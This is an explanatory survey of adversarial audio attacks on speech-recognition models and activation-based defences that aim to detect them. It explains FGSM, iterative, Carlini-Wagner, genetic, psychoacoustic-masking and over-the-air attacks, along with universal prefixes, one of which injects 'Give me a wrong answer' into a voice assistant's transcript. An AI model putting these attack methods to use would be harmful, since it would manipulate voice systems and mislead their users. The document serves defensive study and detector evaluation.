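# Detecting adversarial audio in speech-recognition CNNs from abnormal activations

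## What are adversarial audio examples and speech-recognition CNNs?

An adversarial audio example is a recording that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a speech-recognition model gives a wrong output. For example, a person hears "yes", perhaps with a little hiss, but the model outputs "no". Researchers first found adversarial examples in images and extended the idea to audio a few years later. Adversarial audio is a practical concern because phones and home speakers act on spoken commands, and a harmless-sounding clip could contain a command that nobody in the room hears.

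One family of defences checks the thousands of intermediate numbers that a neural network produces as it turns sound into a word, and flags a recording when those numbers differ from the ones that ordinary speech produces. The central experiments, from 2019 and 2020, targeted a small convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters over an image or, in this case, over a picture of sound.

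### From sound wave to word

Most voice interfaces run two models. A small one on the device listens all the time for a trigger such as "Hey Siri", and the device sends audio to a much larger model on a server only after a match. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, attributes this split to the cost and privacy risk of streaming everything. The small model's task is called keyword spotting, and Warden released a public dataset for it. The second version has 105,829 recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers, each at most one second long. The usual test has twelve labels: ten commands ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop", "go"), one label for any other word and one for silence. A model that assigns a short clip to one of a fixed list of words is called a command classifier.

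A microphone sampling at 16 kHz turns one second of sound into 16,000 numbers, each a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. CNNs designed for images work poorly on such a list. Gouda, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Speech Recognition*, compare it to a picture 16,000 pixels wide and one pixel high, which is too thin for a square filter to be useful. The first step is therefore usually to convert the sound into a grid of time against frequency, where neighbouring cells are related in both directions.

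Tang and Lin (2017), in *Honk*, describe how the command classifier that Google published with TensorFlow prepares its input. The classifier cuts the clip into frames of 30 milliseconds (480 samples) and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so consecutive frames share two thirds of their samples. For each frame it computes 40 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the frame's spectrum. A Fourier transform first measures the frame's energy at each frequency. A bank of filters then pools the frequencies into bands spaced on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception, so the bands are narrower at low frequencies. The classifier takes the logarithm of each band's energy and applies a discrete cosine transform, which turns these values into coefficients that are nearly uncorrelated. The clip's 101 frames form a grid of 101 by 40, which reduces 16,000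 samples to 4,040 numbers.

The MFCC step is still in use, although López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* that deep networks do as well or better without the final cosine transform. *Tartar* (2026), which presents a model that reads the raw waveform, treats MFCCs as the typical preprocessing that such models replace.

The grid then enters the CNN, whose first convolutional layer has 64 filters, each covering 20 frames by 8 coefficients. At every position, a filter multiplies the 160 numbers it covers by its learned weights and adds up the products, and the network replaces any negative result with zero. The result is an activation, the number that one unit of the network outputs for a given input. It is large where the patch of sound resembles the pattern in the filter's weights. The network keeps only the largest activation in each two-by-two block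 and passes these values to a second convolutional layer, which has 64 filters of 10 by 4.

That second layer is also the last convolutional layer, and its activations go directly to the output layer. Tang and Lin count about 332,000 multiplications in the output layer for twelve labels, or nearly 28,000 activations per clip. For each label, the output layer computes a weighted sum of these activations, called the label's logit. The softmax function then converts the twelve logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Any information this network uses to tell "yes" from "no" must therefore be present in the last convolutional layer's activations, so that layer is a natural place to look for signs of an attack.

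The classifier is small and only moderately accurate. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Power Consumption of Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's single-board computer, where it took 146 milliseconds per clip. Tang and Lin measured 87.8% accuracy for Google's version, so it misclassifies about one in eight clean clips, meaning recordings that nobody has altered to fool the model. Keyword spotting has since improved, and *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026) reports accuracy above 98% for the top systems on Warden's dataset. CNNs remain in use where power is scarce, and Warlewski, Czeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device*, report 93.8% accuracy for one on an 11-class version of the task.

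Unlike a command CNN, a transcription system turns speech of any length into text. It cannot keep a score for every possible sentence, because there are far too many. DeepSpeech, the system attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), instead outputs a probability for every character in each of 50 frames per second. A decoder then looks for the most likely text by merging repeated characters and deleting blanks, so that "a a b", two blanks and "b" reduce to "abb". DeepSpeech is also a recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, while most recent transcription systems use the transformer architecture. A result about activations in a two-layer command CNN does not automatically apply to either. Transformer-based systems are still vulnerable, however. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña and Weißl, 2026) reports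 making them fail in 98% of attempts without any access to their internals.

### What makes an example adversarial

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. The definition that grew out of their work fits sound just as well. Let x be a clean clip, C(x) the label that the model assigns to it, and suppose that label is correct. An adversarial example is a clip

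x′ = x + δ, with δ small and C(x′) ≠ C(x).

The added signal δ is the perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the common ways to measure how small it is: the number of input values changed, the Euclidean length of δ, or the largest change to any single value. For audio, Carlini and Wagner later used decibels to compare the peak of δ with the peak of the recording x. At −31 dB, the perturbation's peak is about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. None of these measures tracks human hearing exactly.

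An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce an output the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. How much untargeted attacks matter depends on the system. Carlini and Wagner thought they were mostly uninteresting for transcription, since turning "sentence" into "sentense" gains an attacker little. *TransferBreaker* (2026) disputes this, arguing that an attacker who wants to evade content moderation or an audit log needs only a transcript bad enough to be useless. Untargeted attacks clearly matter for a command classifier, because nearly every wrong output is a different command or a missed one.

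Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input value changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most submit clips and read the scores. However, an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an attacker can therefore create examples using their own model and use them against the target. Most of the experiments on command classifiers feed the altered file directly to the model, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between.

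### Four attacks that recur in the experiments

*LanCe* (Xu, Yu and Chen, 2019) presents one of the central detectors for audio and tests it against four attacks. Without a defence, the paper's command classifier labelled only 10% of clips correctly under the fast gradient sign method, 5% under its iterated form, 4% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 13% under the genetic attack.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient gives, for every input value, the direction that increases the model's error. FGSM moves all the values at once by the same small amount ε, each in its own harmful direction:

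x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J is the error for the correct label y. One gradient computation is enough. The method works because tiny changes add up. If a unit takes a weighted sum of n inputs and its weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the unit's sum by εmn. With 16,000 inputs, weights of 0.1 and steps of 0.001, the shift is 1.6, although no single input has moved by more than a thousandth.

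The basic iterative method (BIM), introduced by Kurakin and colleagues, replaces the single step of FGSM with many smaller ones. After each step, it recomputes the gradient, which FGSM computes only once, and clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. On a large image classifier, FGSM with a high ε made the image unrecognizable even to people. BIM's finer perturbations left the image intact and caused more errors, but it stopped improving once ε passed a moderate value.

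The Carlini-Wagner attack asks for the smallest change that works. It searches for a δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t),

where the first term penalises a large perturbation, the second penalises any output other than the target t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. A good choice of ℓ falls to zero as soon as the target leads, so that the search spends no effort on making the model more confident than it needs to be. The attack is slow and very effective. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong phrases at random for each, and got DeepSpeech to output every one of them exactly, with perturbations averaging −31 dB. Each example took about an hour on one graphics card.

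All three methods need the gradient with respect to the sound wave, so they must differentiate through the MFCC step between the wave and the network. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, believed there was no efficient way to compute gradients through this step and built an attack that doesn't use them. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that differentiates through a similar step, which showed that MFCCs don't protect against white-box attacks. The gradient-free attack is still useful because it works as a black-box attack.

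The attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the clip, each with different random noise, and ranks them by the score the model gives the target word. In each round, it combines pairs of copies, favoring high-ranking ones, into new copies and adds a little fresh noise. To keep the noise quiet, the attack changes only some of the clip's 16-bit samples, and only the eight lowest-order bits of those. This limits each change to less than 0.8% of the format's maximum amplitude, which is small relative to a loud recording but larger relative to a faint one.

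The researchers attacked a TensorFlow CNN that recognized spoken commands with 90% accuracy. They drew 500 clips, 50 for each of ten commands, and tried to turn each clip into each of the other nine words. Of these 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded within the limit of 500 rounds, with a median time of 37 seconds. Untargeted attacks succeeded every time. The researchers then had 23 people label 1,500 of the successful clips. Listeners gave the original word in 89% of cases, the attacker's target in 0.6%, and something else in 9.4%. The roughly one clip in ten that listeners no longer heard as the original word fits the definition of an adversarial example less well, because the perturbation changed what people heard.

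### How to score a detector

A detector of adversarial audio usually gives each clip a suspicion score and flags the clip if the score exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold affects both the detection rate, which is the share of adversarial examples flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean clips flagged.

Suppose that five clean clips score 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.15, and that five adversarial clips score 0.08, 0.14, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.30.

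| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.11 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.18 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The same detector therefore has a detection rate of 100% or 60%, depending on how many false alarms its owner accepts, so a detection rate means little without its false-positive rate.

The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the two rates against each other, and it can be computed without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial clip scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The ten clips above form 25 such pairs. The adversarial clip at 0.08 scores higher than three of the clean clips, the one at 0.14 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. That makes 22 pairs out of 25, or an AUC of 0.88. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect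 separation gives 1. Because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, it doesn't measure performance at the single threshold a detector on a phone has to use.

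## How do audio adversarial examples differ from image ones?

Image and audio attacks both use an optimiser to find small changes to the input that either raise the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, or lower the loss for an output the attacker has chosen. FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack work this way on both pixels and sound samples. Image and audio attacks differ in what the loss has to cover, how the signal reaches the network and which changes people notice.

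### A sentence instead of a label

An attack on a command classifier, like an attack on an image classifier, has to change only one decision. For example, an attack that turns "yes" into "no" succeeds once the logit for "no" exceeds the logit for "yes". A transcription system makes many decisions, and a targeted attack has to control all of them. DeepSpeech's decoder merges repeated characters and deletes blanks, so many frame-by-frame character sequences, called alignments, produce the same text.

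Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a way to train a network when developers know the text of a recording but not the timing of its letters. It adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that reduce to the text:

P(text) = Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i),

where π runs over those alignments and y_i(π_i) is the probability that the network gives, in frame i, to the character that the alignment has there. The CTC loss is −log P(text).

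For a two-frame clip and the text "a", a network might give "a" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 in successive frames, and the blank 0.3 and 0.4. Three alignments reduce to "a": "a" twice, "a" then blank, and blank then "a". Their probabilities are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.15, so P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The number of alignments grows exponentially with the length of the clip, but dynamic programming computes the sum quickly. In training, the developer adjusts the network to lower the loss for the correct text, while an attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the sound to lower the loss for a different text.

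Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target transcription required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while a longer original recording made the attack easier. Silence was the easiest target: a perturbation below −45 dB could make DeepSpeech output nothing for any phrase. This partly explains why longer recordings help, since the attacker can erase unwanted sounds and keep those that nearly spell the target. Producing one character per frame, or 50 per second, required a louder perturbation of −18 dB.

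Minimizing the CTC loss also makes some unnecessary changes to the audio. If the target is "ABCD" and the system already outputs "ABCX", minimizing the loss still makes the "A" more A-like, although only the last letter needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore fixed one alignment of characters to frames and stopped optimizing each frame once the right character was the most likely. This reduced the average distortion from −31 to −38 dB. However, the quieter examples were reliable only against a decoder that takes the most likely character in every frame. A decoder that weighs many candidate sentences often produced a transcription close to the target but not identical.

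Timing matters in older speech recognisers too. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, a toolkit in which a neural network scores phonetic units and a separate search assembles them into words. Before optimising, their attack finds the stretch of the recording that best suits each part of the target sentence. It succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes for a ten-second file.

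A command classifier's fixed list of labels makes detection easier. A defender can run clean examples of "yes" through the classifier and record the activations they normally produce, then do the same for the other labels. There is no comparable list of all sentences, so a detector for a transcription system needs another standard for normal activations.

### Features between the sound and the network

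An image network usually receives the pixels themselves, perhaps rescaled. Most speech networks receive features computed from the sound, and one sound sample affects many of them. In the command classifier described above, the frames overlap, so a sample in the middle of the clip belongs to three of them. Changing it can alter 120 of the 4,040 numbers the CNN receives. Each filter in the first layer spans 20 frames, so the change reaches 22 consecutive positions of the filter.

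An attacker can't choose audio features one by one, because together they have to correspond to an actual sound. Some early attacks computed target features and then reconstructed a waveform from them, but Schönherr and colleagues note that people mostly heard the results as noise. Their attack avoids this step by differentiating through the feature extraction, as Carlini and Wagner's does.

Because that extraction takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, a little added sound changes the features most in quiet bands. Adding 1 unit of energy to a band that holds 100 raises its logarithm by 0.01, but adding the same unit to a band that holds 1 raises it by 0.69.

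Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, failed to make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence. They measured how the CTC loss changed as they moved from a clean recording in the FGSM direction and towards a known adversarial example. In the FGSM direction, the loss fell faster at first but then levelled off. Towards the adversarial example, it kept falling, and the target sentence appeared once the loss dropped below about 10. They attributed the failure to the nonlinearity of the MFCC step and the many recurrent layers, and concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed for images, doesn't hold for audio.

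The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion because it changed the medium, the network and the task at once. In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM works on DeepSpeech when the attacker will accept any wrong transcription. Xu and colleagues showed that it also works on command classifiers. The difficulty seems to come more from trying to make a deep recurrent network output an exact sentence in one step than from sound itself. FGSM is therefore a fair, if weak, test for a detector that guards a command classifier, but a detector for targeted attacks on transcription has to be tested against iterative attacks.

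### Loudness and masking in place of pixel distance

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit the largest change to any pixel. The decibel measure that Carlini and Wagner used is the audio counterpart:

dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |x|).

Many later studies instead report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the average power of the recording with that of the perturbation:

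SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_x / P_δ).

A quiet perturbation has a very negative value on the first scale but a high SNR. At an SNR of 20 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the recording's power, and at 0 dB it has as much power as the recording. The first scale depends on the loudest sample and SNR depends on the whole clip, so values on one can't be converted to the other.

The size of a change to an audio clip doesn't predict very well whether people will hear it, whereas a small pixel distance is normally enough to make a change to an image invisible. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) played single clips to listeners recruited online and asked whether there was any background noise. Listeners said yes for 19% of clean clips and 66% of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

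Masking gives the attacker a better criterion. A loud tone makes weaker tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, and MP3 compression uses this effect to decide which parts of a recording to throw away. Schönherr and colleagues took the hearing thresholds from MP3 coding and used them as the limit for their perturbation. Qin and colleagues calculated such a threshold for overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and added a penalty to the loss:

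ℓ_θ = average over frequencies k of max(p_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0),

where p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k and θ_x(k) is the highest level that the recording can hide there. The penalty is zero for anything below the threshold, so the attack has no reason to make an inaudible sound quieter still. The attack runs in two stages, because the penalty was hard to minimise from a standing start. The first stage finds a small perturbation that fools the model. The second removes the cap on its size and moves its energy under the threshold.

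Qin and colleagues' attack made Lingvo, a Google transcription system, output exactly the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings they tried. Listeners reported noise in 23% of the altered clips, a rate that did not differ significantly from that for clean clips. But when listeners heard both versions and picked the more natural one, they chose the clean clip 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

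A masked perturbation can be numerically large and still go unnoticed by listeners, so its size alone is of little use for detection. Masking also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because it favours energy near loud frequencies, where the logarithm makes the features least responsive. None of the four attacks that Xu and colleagues ran against their command classifier includes a masking term, so a detector that catches all four has not necessarily been tested on masked perturbations.

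### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

When a clip is played aloud, the loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, the walls add echoes, and the room adds noise. Echoes have no close equivalent in photography. The microphone picks up the direct sound together with delayed copies of earlier sound, so at 16,000 samples per second, echoes that last 0.3 seconds mix each sample with the previous 4,800. Engineers describe this mixing with an impulse response, the recording that a single click would produce in the room. Convolving a clip with the impulse response, which means adding up delayed and weakened copies of the clip, simulates playing it in that room.

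Carlini and Wagner's original audio examples did not survive playback, and even random noise added to the file could break them. Making them robust to such noise required about 10 dB of extra distortion, and making them robust to MP3 compression required about 15 dB. Kurakin and colleagues had already shown that image examples can survive printing and photographing. But robust image attacks also need extra distortion. Qin and colleagues note that physical image attacks need more than 16 times as much distortion as digital ones.

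Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, carried over the method that researchers had used for printed images. Those researchers had optimised an image over many random rotations, sizes and brightness levels at once. Yakura and Sakuma optimised sound over many rooms:

minimise over δ: E_{h,w} [ loss(MFCC(h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w), t) + ε‖δ‖ ].

Here B keeps only the part of the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that ordinary equipment reproduces well. ∗ is convolution with h, an impulse response drawn from a collection of 615; w is random noise; t is the target phrase; and E is the average over rooms and noise.

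Yakura and Sakuma hid three phrases ("hello world", "open the door" and "ok google") in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. DeepSpeech transcribed the phrase correctly in all ten plays of each clip, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio, and no participant in a listening test heard the phrases. The SNR ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, at which the perturbation is almost as powerful as the music. They selected these clips by playing 500 intermediate versions for each combination of music and phrase, which took more than 18 hours, and reporting the version with the quietest perturbation that always worked. The result shows that such clips exist, but it is weaker evidence of how often a single attempt would succeed.

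Qin and colleagues tested full sentences, but only in simulated rooms. In those rooms, neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor Qin's masked ones ever produced the target transcription. Training the perturbation on 1,000 simulated rooms raised the success rate to 63% in new rooms, and adding the masking penalty lowered it to 50%. The masking no longer hid the perturbation well, as listeners reported noise in 83% of these clips, compared with 6% of clean ones. Methods of this kind first find a working example and then refine it. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, instead handled masking and room effects in a single optimisation, during which a neural network generates new impulse responses.

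Precise attacks are still difficult in 2026 when the audio is played through a speaker. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, targeted wav2vec 2.0, a widely used transformer model, and optimised each perturbation over more than 700 simulated rooms. The best version produced the exact target transcript in four of ten plays from a portable speaker to a laptop, and people still heard the perturbation as noise. Without the room simulation, none of the ten plays succeeded.

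Oddly, the same attack without a masking penalty also failed in all ten plays, so Protopopov concluded that masking makes an attack more robust. A simpler possibility is that the extra optimisation time helped more than the masking did. The masked version was optimised for 11.5 hours and the unmasked one for one hour, because the procedure strengthens the penalty only after the attack has worked in every simulated room.

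Over-the-air attacks work better when any wrong transcription will do than when they must produce a specific one. Their effect is measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) played 100 altered utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, against 7% for clean recordings played through the same equipment. The test used one kind of indoor setting and three speakers, but playback alone cannot explain a gap this large.

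A single broadcast of adversarial audio also reaches every microphone within earshot, whereas a printed patch or sticker has to be in front of the camera it is meant to fool. But a patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, as long as it stays within its small area. Its closest audio counterpart is a short burst of sound played before or after the speech rather than mixed into it.

When adversarial audio is played through a speaker, the attacker has to use a stronger perturbation, which should be easier to detect. But echo and noise also change the activations that harmless speech produces, so a detector that has learned normal activations from clean files may raise false alarms in a real room.

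### One moment of speech affects the next

Speech is ordered in time, and recognisers use earlier audio to interpret what follows. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also depend on each other, but they have no such order. Schönherr and colleagues expected image defences to work less well on speech for this reason, though they didn't test it. Defenders can also use this dependence over time to detect attacks, which isn't possible with images. One detector looks for transcriptions that change when the recogniser processes only part of the recording.

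Timing can also make an attack fail. Wav2vec 2.0 cuts sound into short windows, and an attacker who plays a clip into a room can't know where the cuts will fall. Protopopov added random lengths of silence during optimisation to handle this. The best attack worked in four of ten plays with this step and one of ten without it, although ten plays are too few to measure the difference precisely.

A universal prefix is a short sound, computed once, that changes how a system transcribes whatever speech comes after it. Many recent transcription systems, including OpenAI's Whisper, have a decoder that writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, until it produces a marker that ends the transcript. An attacker can exploit this dependence with a prefix that triggers the marker at the start, so that the speech that follows is not transcribed. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*,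 Wong and Shen (2025) trained a 0.64-second prefix that made one small version of Whisper output nothing for 95% of clips.

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) extended the idea to 13 models, with prefixes of about one second. One mode inserts a phrase before the speaker's own words and worked in 97.6% of digital tests. Another replaces the whole transcript with a sentence the attacker chooses and worked in 93.4%. When the audio was played through a loudspeaker, the two modes succeeded in 91.5% and 89.5% of attempts. The over-the-air tests covered three of the models, and in the indoor tests the loudspeaker was 10 to 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop. In a car at 40 to 50 miles per hour, the success rate fell to between 73% and 83%.

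The prefixes imitate notification tones and car horns, but listeners rated their naturalness at only 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real sounds. In one demonstration, a prefix inserted "Give me a wrong answer" before a user asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States, and the assistant named Albuquerque.

An attacker who wants to disturb live speech with a tailored perturbation must have it ready before the words are spoken, a problem that doesn't arise with a still image. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the next words from the opening of an utterance, and a second network to turn the prediction into a three-second perturbation at an SNR of 20 dB. In the best setting, the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 2% to 36%, compared with 15% for a version that used the sound alone. That setting assumes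 no delay, but the system takes about 0.6 seconds to produce a perturbation. With the same one-second opening and a delay of half a second, the error rate rose to only 16%, while the version without predictions raised it to 20%.

Most of these differences matter less for a command classifier, which takes one second of sound and outputs a single word. An attacker has little earlier speech to exploit and no output sequence to cut short. A detector also can't check a longer transcript for consistency, which is one reason to examine the network's activations instead.

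### Does an attack on one speech model work on another?

Adversarial examples commonly transfer between image models, but much less reliably between speech models. The prefixes that Wong and Shen trained on one small version of Whisper had no effect on an even smaller version, and vice versa. In the demonstration with the voice assistant, Zoom was transcribing the same conversation, and its transcript contained the user's question without the inserted phrase. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the prefix is hard to notice, but it also suggests that a prefix made for Whisper had no effect on Zoom's recogniser.

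Two studies from June 2026 seem to conflict on whether attacks transfer between model families. Xie and colleagues trained their attack on CTC models and tested it on Whisper, where it had almost no effect. Liao and colleagues trained theirs on Whisper and tested it on CTC models, where it caused about 40% word errors. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) also tested transfer from a CTC model to Whisper, but with far louder perturbations.

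| Study | Attack made on | Tested on | Perturbation | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 (CTC) | HuBERT (CTC) | 3 seconds, SNR 20 dB | 5–19% (clean: 2%) |
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT | Whisper-small | 3 seconds, SNR 20 dB | 4.1–5.3% (clean: about 4%) |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 | whole clip, resynthesised | 40% and 42% |
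| Jin and colleagues | DeepSpeech2 (CTC) | Whisper-large-v3 | whole clip, SNR about 9 dB | 51%, or 77% with an extra loss term |

The two June results are compatible because the attacks share little except their purpose. Xie and colleagues added quiet noise to three seconds of an utterance and left the rest clean. Whisper processes up to 30 seconds at once, and its decoder can use the clean words on either side to fill in a damaged one. Whisper also starts from a mel spectrogram, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn their own features from the raw waveform, so noise tuned to one kind of input may not affect a model that uses the other. Xie and colleagues offer these as plausible reasons the attack failed against Whisper, but didn't test them separately. They did rule out some other explanations, because the attack still failed when they used a second source model, a single fixed perturbation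 for all clips, or the true upcoming words.

Liao and colleagues altered the internal features that WavLM, a general-purpose speech model, extracts from speech, rather than adding noise to the waveform. They then used a speech synthesiser to turn the shifted features back into sound. The change covers the whole clip and has no limit on waveform distance, yet people who transcribed the altered speech had a word error rate of only 5%. In the same study, most ordinary waveform attacks from Whisper transferred poorly to the CTC models, which agrees with Xie and colleagues. Using WavLM may also have helped, because it is closely related to HuBERT, so the attack disturbs features similar to those the target relies on.

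Jin and colleagues show that perturbations made using CTC models can also cause errors in Whisper. However, their perturbation was loud. At an SNR of about 9 dB, it had roughly 13 times as much power, relative to the speech, as one at 20 dB. An automatic quality metric rated the clips 1.7 out of 5, so plain noise may have caused some of the errors. This attack spoiled more than half of the characters in 29.5% of clips, while a quieter one in the same study, at 15 dB, did so in only 10.5%. Adding a loss term that pulls the clip towards the low-level acoustic features of a recording of the target sentence raised these figures to 60% for the louder attack and 42% for the quieter one.

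Weak transfer between models would help a defender, because an attacker without access to the model would have to send it many queries, which the defender might notice. However, none of these three studies tested a small CNN that recognizes spoken commands. Google published one such CNN with TensorFlow, so an attacker whose target runs an unmodified copy can compute gradients directly and doesn't need transfer.

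## Why should an attack leave abnormal activations?

The activation check for audio comes from a hypothesis about image networks. A unit in a CNN outputs a large number whenever its input matches the pattern in its weights, even if a person would see nothing recognisable there. Xu, Yu and Chen (2019) argued in *DoPa* that a meaningless pattern can therefore activate a unit much more strongly than a real object can. They proposed that an attack succeeds because its meaningless pattern produces activations large enough to outweigh those from the rest of the image, and that activations this large should be detectable. Xu and colleagues repeated the argument later that year in *LanCe*, which adds a way to repair the altered input.

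Their main example is the adversarial patch, a small image that an attacker can print and place in any scene. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) showed that such a patch can make a classifier report the attacker's chosen class and ignore the rest of the picture. The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any values, so the patch doesn't have to look like an object.

### Activation maximisation

To support the hypothesis, Xu and colleagues used activation maximisation, which searches for the input that makes one chosen unit as active as possible. The technique comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who wanted to see what individual units detect. The search starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

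X ← X + η · ∂A(X)/∂X,

where X is the image, A(X) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. Repeating this many times is much like running an iterative attack against one internal unit instead of the network's output.

Xu and colleagues ran the search with and without constraints that keep the image looking natural. The constrained search produced three patterns containing recognisable objects, with a mean activation of 3.5, while the unconstrained search produced three meaningless patterns with a mean activation of 110. The researchers took this as proof that units can't distinguish meaningful patterns from meaningless ones.

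This effect is well known. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to these methods, reports that unconstrained searches produce noise and fine repetitive textures that strongly activate the network, and describes these patterns as closely related to adversarial examples. Pooling and strided convolution (moving a filter several pixels at a time) seem to be part of the cause, because they create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers get natural-looking images by penalising fine detail, by requiring the activation to stay high when the image is slightly shifted or rotated, or by searching only among images that a separate model rates as realistic.

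But every such constraint excludes some images from the search, so the best image found under constraints can't have a higher activation than the best image overall. This guarantees the direction of the gap, but its size depends on the settings. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to match the magnitude of a real image. The update rule in *DoPa* has no such limit. For a unit that takes a weighted sum of pixels, each step raises the activation by η times the sum of the squared weights. If that sum is 1 and η is 0.5, an activation that starts at 0 reaches 110 after 220 steps and 220 after 440 steps.

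The experiment shows that inputs other than real objects can produce large activations, but it doesn't show that attacks do. An attacker wants a different label and has no reason to push any unit further than that requires. The evidence is also limited to six displayed patterns, and neither paper names the network or layer they came from.

### From a suspicious region to a detector

Xu and colleagues defined two inconsistency scores, one based on input patterns and the other on activations. Each score is one minus the similarity between an input and a reference for the predicted class. They used the input-pattern score for images and the activation score for audio, because they thought sound loses its recognisable structure when converted to MFCCs.

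The image detector begins by finding the part of the picture that activated the network most. After the network has classified the image, the detector adds up the activations of all K filters at each position (x, y) in the last convolutional layer:

A_T(x, y) = Σ_k A_k(x, y).

This is a simplified form of class activation mapping. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) describes the usual method, which weights each filter by its contribution to a class before summing. The unweighted sum shows the most active region, regardless of which class that region supports.

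The detector crops the image to that region and applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which measures how much coarse and fine detail the crop contains. Xu and colleagues had noticed that patches have more fine detail than natural objects. Another group, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *PatchZero*, likewise found that patches tend to be highly textured. An adaptive threshold then turns the transform into a grid of ones and zeros, P, and the detector compares it with a reference grid R for the predicted class:

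D = 1 − |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|.

The fraction is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of cells that are 1 in both grids divided by the number that are 1 in at least one. Suppose P has 300 ones, R has 400 and they share 250. Then 450 cells are 1 in at least one grid, the similarity is 0.56 and D is 0.44. The detector flags an image when D exceeds 0.46, so it would not flag this one. If they shared only 240 cells, D would be 0.48 and the detector would flag the image.

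Xu and colleagues made their patches using Inception-V3 and tested them on that network and two others. They compared their detector with a 2018 method by Jamie Hayes, which locates the patch from a map of the pixels that most influence the output.

| Network | Xu and colleagues | Hayes's method |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 91% | 88% |
| VGG-16 | 90% | 89% |
| ResNet-18 | 89% | 85% |

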